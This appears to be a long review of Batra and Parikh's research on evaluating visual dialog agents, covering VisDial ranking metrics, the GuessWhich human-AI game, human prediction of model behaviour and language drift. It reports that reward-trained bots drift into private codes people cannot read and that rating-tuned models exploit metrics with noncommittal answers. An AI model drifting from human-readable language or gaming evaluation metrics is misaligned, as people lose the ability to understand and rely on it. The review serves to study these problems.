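# Dhruv Batra's work on evaluating AI agents through cooperative human-AI games

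## How agents that talk about images were scored without people

Dhruv Batra and Devi Parikh are computer scientists who led research groups at Virginia Tech, Georgia Tech and Facebook AI Research. They helped create VQA (visual question answering), a 2015 dataset that tests whether a machine can answer a single question about a photograph. Their groups then worked on visual dialog, in which an AI answers a series of questions about an image, using the earlier exchanges as context. One intended use was to help people with impaired sight understand their surroundings.

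Chattopadhyay, Yadav and colleagues, including Batra and Parikh, argued in *Evaluating Visual Conversational Agents via Cooperative Human-AI Games* (2017) that an agent meant to help people should be measured by how well people do with it. They complained that researchers routinely measured progress "in isolation, without a human in the loop". Testing with people is slower and more expensive than using a fixed dataset, so their argument matters only if scores obtained without people are poor guides to how useful an agent is. Two such scores were in use for visual dialog. A static metric is computed on a fixed dataset with no person interacting with the AI. AI-AI evaluation scores an agent by how well it performs a joint task with another AI. Batra and his colleagues had designed both.

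### Ranking a hundred answers

Das, Kottur and colleagues (2016) built the VisDial dataset in *Visual Dialog* by pairing workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk in a live chat. One worker saw only a one-line caption and asked questions to imagine the scene. The other saw the photograph and answered. Each dialog had ten questions and their answers, and an early release contained one dialog for each of about 120,000 photographs.

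Marking free-form answers automatically is hard, because "yes", "yeah" and "I think so" may all be right, and the word-overlap formulas borrowed from machine translation correlate poorly with human judgement of dialog. Das and colleagues therefore had agents rank candidate answers instead. For each question, the agent receives the photograph, its caption, the human dialog so far, the new question and 100 candidate answers. One candidate is the answer the human typed. The others are the answers to the 50 most similar questions in the dataset, the 30 most popular answers ("yes", "2", "white") and enough random ones to fill the list. The agent's score depends only on where it ranks the human's answer.

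Suppose the correct answer ranks 1st, 4th and 10th on three questions. The mean rank (MR) is (1 + 4 + 10) / 3 = 5, and lower is better. The mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of 1 divided by each rank, here (1 + 0.25 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.45, and higher is better. MRR is most sensitive to changes near the top of the ranking. Moving an answer from 2nd to 1st adds 0.5 to that question's score, while moving one from 20th to 19th adds about 0.003, even though both moves change MR by the same amount.

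Das and colleagues ran this test on two kinds of model. Generative models compose an answer word by word, and for the test they rank the candidates by the probability they assign to each. Discriminative models only learn to rank candidates, so they are of little use in applications that don't supply a list. The discriminative models scored far better. The best of them in the original paper had an MR of 5.46 and an MRR of 0.597, against 17.06 and 0.526 for the generative model with the highest MRR. Das and colleagues attributed this to biases in how they had built the candidate lists, which a model trained on such lists can exploit.

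A deeper problem is that the agent's answers don't affect the rest of the conversation. Das, Kottur and colleagues (2017) wrote in *Learning Cooperative Visual Dialog Agents with Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the machine's answer "is thrown away", because the next question arrives with the recorded human answer in its place. Say the agent's top choice for "How many people are there?" is "three", and the human had typed "two". The agent loses marks on that question and then continues with "two" in its history. It doesn't have to stay consistent with its own mistake or recover from having misled someone. A person who got a vague answer would ask again, but here the next question was already written in reply to the human's answer. If the agent's answer were kept, the conversation would diverge from the recorded one, and there would be no human answer left to score against.

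The recorded conversations also require less memory than their format suggests. Of these conversations, 98% contain a pronoun, which Das and colleagues took as a sign that an agent must keep track of what was said earlier. To check this, Agarwal, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *History for Visual Dialog*, showed crowd workers a photograph and one question without the preceding exchanges. The workers said that they could answer 67% of the 885 questions from the image alone and that only 11% required the history. Many of the pronouns were like the "it" in "Is it sunny?", which doesn't refer to anything said earlier. Schlangen (2019), in *Grounded Agreement Games*, made a similar complaint after looking at a demonstration of the original system with a live user, in which the human questioner seemed to be "doing all the work of keeping the dialogue alive".

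### The dispute over the score

In *Visual Dialogue without Vision or Dialogue*, four Oxford researchers (Massiceti, Dokania and colleagues, 2018) ran the test on a model that used neither the image nor the conversation. The model relied on canonical correlation analysis, a statistical method from the 1930s. The researchers averaged standard word vectors to turn each question and answer into 300 numbers, then computed the two projections under which questions and their recorded answers are most strongly correlated. This training took about two seconds. To rank candidates, the model projects the new question and the 100 answers into the shared space and sorts the answers by how close they are to the question.

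The model's MR was 16.21, compared with 16.79 for the best generative model in the original Visual Dialog paper and 14.23 for the best one published since then. Massiceti and colleagues concluded that much about an answer can be predicted from the wording of the question, and that ranking against a single correct answer penalises other good answers. For example, when asked "Does she have long hair?", their model ranked the recorded answer, "No", 41st. Its top three were "No, it is short hair", "Short" and "No it's short".

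Batra's group answered within months. Das, Parikh and Batra (2019), in *Response to "Visual Dialogue without Vision or Dialogue"*, accused the critics of cherry-picking mean rank, the one metric on which their model looked good. The figures they set side by side included these:

| Generative model | Inputs | MR | MRR | Human answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation model of Massiceti and colleagues | question | 16.21 | 0.303 | 16.8% |
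| Simplest neural model of Das and colleagues | question | 17.89 | 0.505 | 39.8% |
| Neural model of Das and colleagues with the best MR | question, image, history | 16.79 | 0.524 | 42.3% |

Models can tie on MR and still differ widely on MRR. A model that ranks the human answer 1st on one question and 31st on another has an MR of 16 and an MRR of 0.52, while a model that ranks it 16th both times has the same MR and an MRR of 0.06. The correlation model rarely ranked the human answer very low, but it also rarely ranked it first. The reply is therefore correct on the narrow point that the model was not close to the state of the art overall. In a later appendix, Massiceti and colleagues answered that they had only ever made claims about mean rank, and that a low MRR proves little when the top answers are interchangeable. Their evidence was that the recorded answer fell within the model's better-ranked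 cluster 87% of the time, which is rather weak because the model's own correlations defined the cluster. They acknowledged that a proper check would need human judges.

The reply also argued that the finding was not new, because the original paper had already reported that question-only models performed nearly as well as full ones. This is true, but it supports the critics more than the defence. In the table above, adding the image and the whole conversation raises MRR from 0.505 to 0.524. Batra's group later found much the same with stronger models. In *Large-scale Pretraining for Visual Dialog*, Murahari, Batra and colleagues (2019) trained a text-only model that had access to the caption and the conversation but not the photograph. It reached an MRR of 0.644, competitive with several published systems that used the image. Their best model with vision reached 0.691, a smaller gain than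 one would hope for in a test of talking about pictures.

Das, Parikh and Batra conceded that VisDial probably has "many biases and trivial correlations" and that some of the 100 candidates mean the same thing. As a remedy, they asked four people whether each candidate was a correct answer, and used the fraction who said yes as that candidate's relevance. Normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) then adds up the relevance of the top-ranked answers, counting lower positions for less, and divides the sum by the highest attainable. If "yes" has relevance 1 and "I think so" has 0.5, an agent that ranks "I think so" first and "yes" second scores about 0.86 on NDCG but 0.5 on MRR. Parikh told Computer Vision News (2018) that this made evaluation "much more robust", and the organisers of the first Visual Dialog Challenge that year used NDCG to choose the winners. Massiceti and colleagues had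 objected that the change turned the task into classifying candidates, which would favour discriminative models. In their reply, Das, Parikh and Batra rejected this, pointing out that one generative model had beaten its discriminative counterpart on NDCG by 53.67 to 49.58 (out of 100).

When Murahari and colleagues tuned their model to the ratings, NDCG rose from 0.639 to 0.745, but MRR fell from 0.675 to 0.507. The tuned model often gave answers such as "I cannot tell", which raters seldom mark as wrong but which are seldom much help. Murahari and colleagues said they would prefer something like "I think 3 but they are occluded". The ratings also conflicted with the recorded human answers. Agarwal and colleagues found that raters had given the recorded answer zero relevance in about 21% of the rated training questions and 9% of the validation ones. Massiceti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020)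 objected in *A Revised Generative Evaluation of Visual Dialogue* that ranking of any kind does not measure what a generative model would actually say. They proposed comparing the model's own answer with a set of acceptable ones, which fixes that problem but still involves no conversation.

The two groups had similar ideas about what a better test would look like. The Oxford group had suggested checking whether a dialog helps with some further task. In its reply, Batra's group called NDCG "a potentially weak surrogate for human-in-the-loop evaluation", meaning tests in which people interact with the agent. It said that pairing people with agents to achieve a goal would "perhaps be the truest form of evaluation", though expensive.

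### Two bots and a hidden image

Before trying that, the group took the cheaper step of replacing the recorded human with a second bot. In the guessing game of Das and colleagues, the answerer bot (ABOT) receives a photograph and its caption, while the questioner bot (QBOT) receives only the caption. They exchange ten questions and answers in English, and QBOT tries to work out which photograph ABOT has. Here, each of ABOT's answers stays in the conversation and affects the next question.

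After every answer, QBOT predicts the hidden image. The prediction is a vector, the list of numbers that a standard image-recognition network would compute from the photograph. If d(t) is the squared distance between the predicted and the true vector after round t, both bots receive the same reward for that round:

reward(t) = d(t − 1) − d(t)

An exchange that moves the prediction from distance 10 to distance 7 receives a reward of 3, and one that then moves it back to 8 receives −1. Over a whole dialog the intermediate terms cancel, so the rewards sum to the total improvement, d(0) − d(10). The training algorithm makes the words of a rewarded exchange more probable and those of a penalised one less probable.

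Bots starting from nothing would almost never produce a useful English question, so training began with imitation. For 15 passes through the VisDial data, QBOT learned to produce the human questions and ABOT the human answers. Bots trained only this way are the supervised version (SL). To make the reinforcement-learned version (RL), Das and colleagues kept training the same bots through play. They phased the reward in because, after a sudden switch, one bad question or answer could throw the pair off course. At first the bots imitated humans for nine rounds of each dialog and played for reward only in the tenth. Each further pass had one less round of imitation, until the bots played for reward in all ten.

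To score a pair, the researchers sorted about 9,500 unseen photographs by their distance from QBOT's prediction and recorded the correct one's rank. After ten rounds, the RL pair beat the SL pair by more than 3 percentile points. Chattopadhyay and colleagues later described the same result as a rank of about 1,000 for SL and about 500 for RL in a pool of about 10,000 images. The two accounts agree only loosely, since 3 percentile points of 9,500 is about 285 places, but both show a large gain. The RL pair's dialogs also read better. SL bots tended to repeat questions, such as asking "Are they wearing goggles?" four times in a row, and to give safe answers like "I can't tell". RL bots did both less often.

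Reinforcement learning hardly changed ABOT's results on the static 100-candidate test, although the new agent did much better on the other score obtained without people. ABOT's MRR went from 0.436 to 0.428 and its MR from 21.83 to 21.54. Das and colleagues suggested that the RL answers were correct but not what a human would have typed.

The study used people only once, as readers of finished transcripts. They read a dialog and ranked 16 images by how well they matched it. The correct image had an average rank of 2.73 when the RL pair had produced the dialog and 3.70 when the SL pair had. This is good evidence that the RL dialogs were still intelligible and carried more information about the image. It doesn't show how well ABOT would answer a person's questions, because QBOT had chosen all of them.

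Reinforcement learning had changed QBOT as well. The headline gain comes from comparing a pair in which both bots were retrained with a pair in which neither was. When the researchers retrained only one bot and kept its partner fixed, the pair did worse than the fully retrained one. They also reported that the RL questioner had shifted towards questions that ABOT was good at answering. Some of the improvement from 1,000 to 500 therefore came from QBOT's better questions and better final guess, and ABOT would lose that part with a new partner. In GuessWhich, where the RL advantage disappeared, a person replaced QBOT and did both the asking and the guessing.

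## The GuessWhich experiment

GuessWhich is the same image-guessing game with a person as the questioner. Chattopadhyay and colleagues renamed the answerer bot ALICE and paid workers on Mechanical Turk to question it. They tested the answerer because it is more likely than the questioner bot to work with people in practice. For example, someone with impaired sight might ask it about a photograph.

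Chattopadhyay and colleagues described GuessWhich as a "game with a purpose", a kind of game that Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish developed in the 2000s. People play such games together, and their moves produce useful data, such as labels for images or music. GuessWhich replaces one of the players with an AI and measures that AI. They also drew on the computer scientist Barbara Grosz's 2012 proposal to revise the Turing test. A machine passes the original test if people mistake it for a human. To pass Grosz's version, it must work in a team without baffling its teammates, but it need not seem human. In GuessWhich, too, only finding the picture counts, and ALICE gets no credit for sounding like a person.

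### One game

One of the games printed in the paper begins with the caption "A man sitting on a couch with a laptop", written by the open-source captioning program Neuraltalk2. ALICE and the worker both receive the caption. The worker also sees a pool of similar photographs, one of which is the secret image, and picks the one that fits the caption best. In each of the nine rounds that follow, the worker types a question, reads ALICE's answer and picks again. After the ninth round, the worker clicks on photographs one at a time, learning after each click whether it was the right one. The game ends when the worker finds the secret image, and the number of clicks is the team's score.

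Two workers played this pool with different versions of ALICE. Both asked whether there was a television. One version answered "Yes" and the other answered "No I don't see TV". Both workers found the image on their third attempt, although one had received a wrong answer. *GuessWhich*, the code and data released with the study (Chattopadhyay, Yadav and colleagues, 2017), also lists a human-written caption for the image, "A living room area with some couches and a television". That caption doesn't mention a man or a laptop, but the version of ALICE that said there was no TV had described the man's black shirt and black trousers, so it may have been elaborating on the caption used in the game.

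Another of the ten machine captions is plainly wrong. It describes "a young boy holding a nintendo wii game controller", while the human caption describes someone putting toothpaste on a toothbrush. A player who trusted the machine caption started the game looking for the wrong picture.

### Pools, players and pay

The photographs came from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes containing 80 categories of object. ALICE had not seen these photographs in training. To choose secret images, Chattopadhyay and colleagues computed a vector for each photograph with an image-recognition network, averaged the vectors for each category, and took the photograph nearest to each average. This gave them 80 candidates, each a very typical picture of its category.

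For the distractors, they drew three spheres of increasing radius around the secret image in the same vector space and sampled a fixed proportion of photographs from each. They adjusted the largest radius by hand to keep the game from being too easy or too hard. Of the 80 resulting pools, they chose 10 that seemed to be of medium difficulty.

The paper does not give the pool size. In the released data, all ten medium pools contain 20 images, including the secret one, and the code displays 20. The study very likely used 20 as well, but some released settings differ from the study's (the code sets one game per task, while the study had ten).

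Each version of ALICE played with 28 workers, and each worker played all ten pools, for a total of 280 games per version and 560 overall. Workers received $5, plus up to $1 for correct picks during the rounds and up to $2 for finding the image quickly at the end. The researchers made most of the pay fixed because a careful player could still lose through ALICE's mistakes. They put the base rate at about $10 an hour, which implies half an hour for the whole task, or about three minutes per game to ask nine questions and make at least eleven choices among similar photographs.

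Each worker could play at most ten games. People get better at predicting an AI's answers with practice, so a few regular players could have distorted the comparison. The limit gave both versions of ALICE equally inexperienced partners, but every extra batch of games required a new worker. About 23% of those who started did not finish, and the researchers discarded their games. They reported only this overall rate, so more players may have quit with one version than with the other.

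### What happened with people

Workers needed 6.86 ± 0.53 guesses on average with the supervised version (SL) and 7.19 ± 0.55 with the reinforcement-learned one (RL). Mean reciprocal rank, for which higher is better, was 0.27 ± 0.03 with SL and 0.25 ± 0.03 with RL. The margins are 95% confidence intervals, which the researchers estimated by resampling their data 1,000 times. SL did slightly better on both measures, but the text of both the preprint and the published paper says that RL did better on mean reciprocal rank, which contradicts the paper's own table. The error matters little because the difference is well within the margins.

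The researchers also ran a Mann-Whitney U test, which checks whether the ranks in one group tend to be higher than those in the other. It gave p = 0.44, meaning that a difference at least this large would turn up 44% of the time if the two versions were equally good. They added that the averages had moved closer together as they collected more games.

After their ten games, the workers also rated ALICE from 1 to 5 on accuracy, consistency, detail, fluency, and how well it seemed to understand the image and their questions. The two versions did not differ significantly on any of these six ratings either. The ratings are weaker evidence than the game scores because only 28 workers rated each version, and none of them had played with both.

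ALICE gave its human partners little help in either version. The teams needed about seven guesses to find the right image among 20, which Chattopadhyay and colleagues reported as about 25% better than random guessing. Random clicking takes 10.5 guesses on average, so the improvement should be 32% to 35%. (A baseline that numbered the positions from 0 to 19 would average 9.5 and roughly give their figure, but this is a guess.) Either improvement is poor for nine questions. A well-chosen yes/no question halves the candidates if the answer is reliable, so five are enough to single out one image in 20. The workers asked mostly yes/no questions, followed by questions about colour and number.

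Some of the workers' modest success must also have come from the caption. No group ranked the pool from the caption alone or played with a human answerer, so it is hard to say how much ALICE's answers helped, or how much a better answerer could have helped.

### The six teams

Chattopadhyay and colleagues concluded that there is a disconnect between AI-AI and human-AI evaluation, and that progress in the first "does not seem predictive" of progress in the second. There is a good case for this. GuessWhich is very close to the bots' training game and uses the same answerers. In the training game, reinforcement learning had roughly halved the secret image's rank. If a gain that large disappears when a person takes one of the two roles, then smaller gains on tests further removed from actual use deserve even less trust.

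However, that gain belonged to a pair of retrained bots, and the people in GuessWhich played with only one of them. The paper contains the figures needed to separate the two bots' contributions, because the researchers also had both versions of QBOT play with both versions of ALICE. These are the average numbers of guesses:

| Answerer | Person asks | QBOT SL asks | QBOT RL asks |
|---|---|---|---|
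| ALICE SL | 6.9 | 5.6 | 4.7 |
| ALICE RL | 7.2 | 5.3 | 4.7 |

Replacing both SL bots with RL bots reduces the number of guesses by 0.9, and replacing only the questioner, QBOT, gives the same reduction. Replacing only ALICE reduces it by 0.3 when QBOT is the SL version and not at all when QBOT is the RL version. The improvement in bot-only games therefore came mostly from the questioner, the role the human took over.

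This undercuts the claim of a disconnect. Replacing ALICE SL with ALICE RL made little difference with human questioners, as bot-only games with a fixed questioner had suggested. Reinforcement learning had also barely changed ALICE's score on the static test. Only the score for the pair was misleading, because people read it as a score for ALICE.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues noted that the choice of ALICE did not seem to matter among the four bot teams, and that QBOT RL was the better questioner. They also proposed testing QBOT with human answerers, as *Dialog without Dialog Data* (2020) later did with a newer questioner bot. But they did not revise their main conclusion to reflect these observations.

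Later work from Batra's group fits this reading. In *Improving Generative Visual Dialog by Answering Diverse Questions*, Murahari, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2019) reported that training the bots on each other improved their guessing for a few rounds but did "not lead to a better Visual Dialog model". They partly blamed repetitive exchanges, which gave the answerer little new to learn from.

The table's results are also uncertain. Its published caption mentions confidence intervals, but none appear, and the paper does not give the number of bot games. With only ten pools, a difference of 0.3 or even 0.9 could be partly due to chance. Das and colleagues had also found in their much larger pool that retraining both bots worked better than retraining one, so the RL answerer probably had a benefit that the small pools did not show.

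### Why two bots beat a person and a bot

The human teams needed between 1.3 and 2.5 more guesses than the bot teams. This looks odd because a person, unlike QBOT, can see all the photographs while asking questions. The likely explanation is that QBOT hardly depended on ALICE's answers.

In *Examining Cooperation in Visual Dialog Models*, Mironenco, Kianfar and colleagues (2017) rebuilt the supervised bots and corrupted one part of their input at a time. With nothing corrupted, QBOT ranked the correct image above 93.1% of the others after the first round and 92.6% after the tenth, so the nine further rounds did not improve its ranking. Replacing every word of every answer with a random word lowered the result by less than one percentage point. Replacing the words of the caption lowered it by 40 points and left QBOT close to chance. Swapping ALICE's "yes" and "no" answers changed the result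 by less than 0.3 points.

Mironenco and colleagues did not test the RL bots, which may have made more use of the answers. The supervised pair, though, played the game largely by matching a caption to a picture. *The Devil is in the Detail* (Testoni, Shekhar and colleagues, 2019) also examined the game with a bot as questioner and found that high task success did not correspond to good dialogue.

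People rely on the answers, which is a disadvantage when many of them are wrong. A player who is wrongly told that the room has no television, for example, may rule out the correct photograph. Chattopadhyay and colleagues observed that a single wrong answer or a bad caption sometimes misled a player. Wrong answers had little effect on QBOT because it made so little use of any answers.

The way the researchers built the pools probably also helped QBOT, although they do not discuss this. When a caption fits many photographs, QBOT minimises its squared error by predicting the average of their vectors. For "a giraffe standing in the grass near a tree", that would be close to the vector of an average giraffe picture. The secret image was by design the photograph nearest to its category's average, with the distractors scattered around it. QBOT could therefore do well by predicting something typical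 before anyone had asked a question, while the workers had no reason to suspect that the most typical picture was the right one.

Both effects make the bot teams' scores a poor guide to how well a person would do with ALICE. This criticism of AI-AI evaluation is better supported than the one in the paper's abstract, but it concerns the level of performance, and an evaluation can misestimate that level and still rank two agents correctly.

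### How small a benefit the experiment could detect

A non-significant result means little if the study was too small to detect the effect. People with ALICE RL needed an average of 0.33 more guesses than people with ALICE SL. If the two confidence intervals are independent, the margin for that difference is √(0.53² + 0.55²), or about 0.76, which gives a range from 0.43 fewer guesses to 1.09 more.

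The table of bot teams suggests that a better ALICE, on its own, gave a benefit of between 0 and 0.3 guesses. The experiment cannot rule out a benefit of 0.3. If that benefit were real, a study of this size would find a significant difference only about one time in eight. To have an 80% chance of finding it, the researchers would have needed roughly 3,700 games per version, 13 times as many as they had. This would have required about 740 workers and $3,700 in total base pay. A well-funded group could have managed the expense, but finding that many new players, each limited to a single task, would have been harder.

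These figures treat all 280 games as independent, but they were not, because each worker played ten. If some players were much better than others, the true uncertainty is larger. However, both versions were tested on the same ten pools, so comparing them pool by pool would remove the differences in difficulty and might narrow the range. Ten secret images are also a small sample of the photographs that people might ask about.

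The range does exclude a benefit of 0.9 guesses, the full gain of the bot pair in the same pools. One part of the original conclusion therefore still holds, that people who played with the retrained answerer did not get the full improvement that the retrained pair had shown. The data do not show that ALICE RL was no better for people than ALICE SL, and they give little support to the general claim that AI-AI evaluation fails to predict usefulness to people. Testing that claim would require several answerers that clearly differ when they play with the same questioner bot, and enough human games to see whether people rank them in the same order.

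## Two reasons an agent may fail with people: unpredictable behaviour and drifting language

A GuessWhich player has to decide which of the bot's answers to believe, so they need some idea of when the bot goes wrong. They also need to understand the bot's words as the bot uses them. Several groups, including Batra's and Parikh's, studied these two conditions between 2017 and 2020. All the models they used are far weaker than current systems. But the results on how people learn a model's habits and how rewards change a model's language may remain relevant, because they concern people and training methods.

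### Predicting what the model will answer

Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues (2017), in *It Takes Two to Tango*, argued that research on human-AI teams had placed most of the burden on the machine, and that people also need to learn the machine's strengths and quirks. The study came from Parikh's group, and Batra was not an author. The researchers examined a VQA model that answered every question about an image with one of 1,000 stock answers. The model was right about 62% of the time, compared with 83% for people. Its quirks included a tendency to name one of a picture's dominant colours when asked the colour of grass that wasn't there.

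The researchers measured how well people understood this model with two tasks. In failure prediction, a person sees an image and a question and predicts whether the model will answer correctly. In knowledge prediction, the person predicts the model's exact answer, which requires knowing the model's typical mistakes as well as looking at the image.

People who had never seen the model at work were too optimistic about it. In a preliminary study, 88 workers predicted that it would succeed on 75% of questions. Their predictions were correct 59.88% of the time, slightly less often than if they had predicted success every time (61.52%). They often expected the model to count correctly, though VQA models of the time counted badly.

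For the main experiment, the researchers chose seven common questions, such as "Is it raining?" and "How many people are there?". Each worker saw one question paired with 100 images. During the first 50, some workers learned after each prediction either whether the model had been right or what it had answered. Nobody received feedback on the last 50 images, which served as the test.

| Test accuracy | Predicting right or wrong | Predicting the exact answer |
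|---|---|---|
| Simple guess | 58.29% | 31.43% |
| People without feedback | 62.66% | 21.27% |
| People with feedback | 75.75% | 51.11% |

The simple guess in the first column is that the model is always right. In the second, it is the model's most frequent answer to each question, such as "no" for "Is it raining?". (Guessing "no" for all seven questions scores 13.4%.) Feedback raised failure prediction by 13.09 points and answer prediction by almost 30. Learning the model's most frequent answers could account for about 10 of those 30 points. To gain the rest, people had to work out which features of a picture led to which answer, and they made good progress with 50 examples.

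Making the patterns more obvious was less effective. Some workers trained on groups of images that had all received the same answer. They guessed that answer 68.7% of the time in training, but only 41.6% of the time when tested on single images.

The samples were small. With two people per question and condition, each average comes from about 14 people, though the 2017 paper's total of 28 people for the feedback comparison would mean only seven. Even so, a gain of 30 points is hard to attribute to chance, but the gain of 13 is less certain. Each worker also practised on a single question, whereas every question in a conversation may be different. The researchers mention informal tests in which skill at predicting one model carried over to another, but they give no figures.

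The tasks also differ from GuessWhich because the workers saw the picture and predicted the answer, while a GuessWhich player sees the answer and has to infer the picture. Chandrasekaran and colleagues expected the two skills to go together and proposed cooperative games as the next test. Chattopadhyay and colleagues ran such a game and cited the feedback result as the reason for their ten-game limit. GuessWhich therefore measured ALICE's value to beginners, and someone who used such an agent every day might get more out of it. Unfamiliarity could help explain why neither version of ALICE was much use, but it would explain a difference between them only if one were harder to predict, which nobody measured.

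### The dispute over explanations

Learning from feedback takes time, and showing people how the model reached its answer could speed it up. The group tried three ways of doing this. The first was a bar chart of the model's confidence in its top five answers, without the answers themselves. The second was an attention map, which highlights the parts of the image and the words of the question that the model weighted most. The third was Grad-CAM, a technique Batra and Parikh helped develop, which computes a similar map of the image regions that contributed to a particular answer.

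None of the displays significantly improved either kind of prediction. A later version of the study, *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018), also tested the displays without feedback and during training only, and again found no significant benefit. While piloting the tasks, the researchers had noticed that they easily saw patterns in the displays that weren't there. One worker remarked that "looking at the right spot doesn't always mean she will guess correctly".

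With so few people per condition, these null results don't rule out a moderate benefit. The confidence bars also contained little information about when the model would fail. A program that learned to predict failures from the top five confidences alone was right 61.43% of the time, barely better than always predicting success. Another program, which used the confidences for all 1,000 answers, was right 81% of the time, so the model's output contained useful information that the bars left out. The Grad-CAM maps were more informative than the bars. A program that combined the maps with the question reached 73%, compared with 65% for one that used general image features instead of the maps. People do not seem to have used that information.

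Ray, Yao and colleagues (2019) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Can You Explain That?* (first posted as *Lucid Explanations Help*), using a game based on GuessWhich. In their main experiment, 69 workers played 1,469 games, each with five similar images. Some workers alternated between five games with explanations and five without. They won 69.3% of games with explanations and 64.3% of games without. Including the workers who never saw explanations lowers the win rate without explanations to 61.9%.

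The most useful explanation was a list of five related questions with the model's answers to them, shown for every image in the pool. It raised the win rate from 64.5% to 71.5%. In one game, the obvious choice was a photograph with a prominent toilet. The list showed that the model would probably report a toilet in another photograph too, so the player asked about a sink and found the right image. Attention maps alone made no significant difference (64.9% and 66.7%).

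This is less of a contradiction than it seems, because a list of related answers is a sample of the model's behaviour, much like the feedback in the prediction studies. In both sets of experiments, people did better after seeing the model's answers, and attention maps alone gave no measurable help.

Ray and colleagues also let about 60 people decide when to pay for explanations. The players won 47% of the games in which they used explanations and 28% of the others. This is weaker evidence because players used explanations more as play went on, so the games with explanations also tended to have more experienced players. In the main experiment, wrong explanations lowered the win rate, possibly because they made players doubt correct answers.

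*A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* (Alipour, Schulze and colleagues, 2020) was a larger prediction study, which divided 90 people into six groups. Everyone predicted whether a VQA model would be right and then saw its answer, and five of the groups also received explanations before predicting. These five groups predicted better than the control group, but the difference was significant only when the model was wrong, which is when a warning is most useful. They did better even though the control group had much more practice, with about 275 predictions per person against 56 in the group that saw every type of explanation. However, the researchers used a chi-squared test, which treats each person's many predictions as independent and so exaggerates the certainty of the result. Some of the explanations also relied on human annotations of the photographs,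 which a user's own photograph would not have.

The same study gives a good reason not to rely on users' opinions of an explanation. When the model was wrong, people predicted less accurately after explanations they had rated as more helpful. The group that could redraw the attention map and watch the answer change was more confident in its predictions than the other groups with explanations, but less accurate.

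Attention maps did help in one smaller experiment. In *The Impact of Explanations on AI Competency Prediction in VQA*, Alipour, Ray and colleagues (2020) asked people to rank four question types by how well a model handled them. With maps from a newer model, the correlation between people's final rankings and the true order was 0.92, compared with 0.61 without maps. With an older model, it was 0.81 with maps and 0.76 without, a difference that was not significant. Each group had only ten people, and ranking four question types is a much coarser task than predicting a single answer. Still, the result suggests that the earlier failures were partly due to the quality of the maps.

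### Language that works only between bots

Language drift is an agent's movement away from normal human usage when it is rewarded only for task success. It typically begins when developers start rewarding task success in an agent that has already learned to imitate human text. Such agents "slowly lose syntactic and semantic properties of language", as Lu, Singhal and colleagues put it in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (2020). *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019) reported dramatic drift in a pair of translation bots that communicated through an intermediate language. If an agent's partner is a bot that learns at the same time, any wording the partner can decode earns the reward, even if a person could not understand it.

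Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, measured the consequences for people. In their game, a speaker bot describes one of two similar cartoon scenes and a listener has to pick the right one, with a 50% chance of guessing correctly. The researchers trained each speaker with a listener bot that learned alongside it, then tested the speaker with that partner, with people, and with a fixed listener bot that had learned from human captions.

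| Speaker | Training partner | Fixed listener | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invents its own code | 98% | – | 50% |
| Learns captions and the game together | 94% | 71% | 71% |
| Learns captions, then plays for reward | 82% | 63% | 62% |
| Learns captions only | 77% | 73% | 78% |
| Chooses among fixed captioner's suggestions | 83% | 84% | 86% |

The speaker that did best with its training partner was useless to people. Across all the speakers, success with the fixed listener predicted success with people, but success with the training partner did not. AI-AI evaluation can therefore be informative if the partner learned its language from people and did not adapt to the agent under test. QBOT and ABOT, by contrast, had adapted to each other through reinforcement learning.

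Bots can give private meanings even to fluent, accurate sentences. In a further test, Lazaridou and colleagues let the speaker choose only among captions that people had written for the correct scene. When training changed only how the speaker chose, its partner bot picked the right scene 88% of the time and people did so 92% of the time. When training also adjusted both bots' image-processing networks, the partner's success rose to 96% and people's fell to 88%. In one game the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both scenes. A person could only guess, but the partner picked the right one. The bots may have come to use the sentence for a yellow hat, or even for a darker picture.

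It has not been established that language drift caused the GuessWhich result. Workers rated both versions of ALICE as similarly fluent, which gives no sign of drift. But fluency ratings would not reveal private meanings like the one in the hat example, and nobody tested for those.

One remedy is to train a bot with several partners, since a private code is less useful when others don't share it. Agarwal, Gurumurthy and colleagues (2018) tried this in *Community Regularization of Visually-Grounded Dialog*, using their own versions of QBOT and ABOT. A single pair soon produced questions such as "do you recognize the guy and age is the adult?". They then trained one questioner with three answerers, or three questioners with one answerer, and picked a pair at random for each batch of images.

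They asked 61 people to rank transcripts from four systems, covering 102 images, from 1 (best) to 4. For answer relevance, the single pair averaged 3.77, the supervised bots 2.09, and the answerer with three questioners 1.84. The extra partners did not reduce success at finding the image. The single pair's poor ranking conflicts with the original experiment by Das and colleagues, in which the reinforcement-learned dialogs read better than the supervised ones. This may be because the two teams used different networks. People only read the transcripts, so the study doesn't show that they would have played better with these bots.

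### Separating what to ask from how to word it

In *Dialog without Dialog Data*, a team that included Batra and Parikh tried to keep a questioner bot's language from drifting and tested the bot in live games with people. The bot sees a small pool of images, asks questions about the secret one and guesses which it is. The researchers left out the caption because it had given away so much in the earlier game.

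The bot first learned from single questions and never saw a human dialog. The VQA dataset contains pairs of similar photographs for which the same question has different answers, such as two pictures of birds with the question "What is in the bird's beak?". Each pair is in effect a guessing game with one question, written by a person. The bot learned to produce that question and to choose the right photograph once it had the answer.

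The researchers split the bot into a planner, which decides what to ask, and a speaker, which words the question. The speaker receives only the planner's decision, expressed as a code of 128 variables with four possible values each. During the single-question stage, training favoured codes from which the speaker could reconstruct the human question. It also penalised codes whose probabilities were far from uniform, which discouraged the bot from encoding irrelevant details.

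The researchers then froze the speaker, so the bot could no longer change how it turned a code into English. They trained the rest of the bot on games with several questions, where the only guidance was which image was correct. For 20 passes through the data, the bot learned to keep track of the answers while the part that chose the questions stayed fixed. For five more passes, it also learned to choose better questions.

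For comparison, they used a bot with only the single-question training and a conventional bot without the discrete code, the penalty or a frozen speaker. The table gives the share of games in which each bot found the image.

| Questioner | Bot answers (9 images, 9 questions) | Person answers (4 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Single-question training only | 18% | 22.92% |
| Conventional | 78% | 44.90% |
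| Frozen speaker | 53% | 69.39% |

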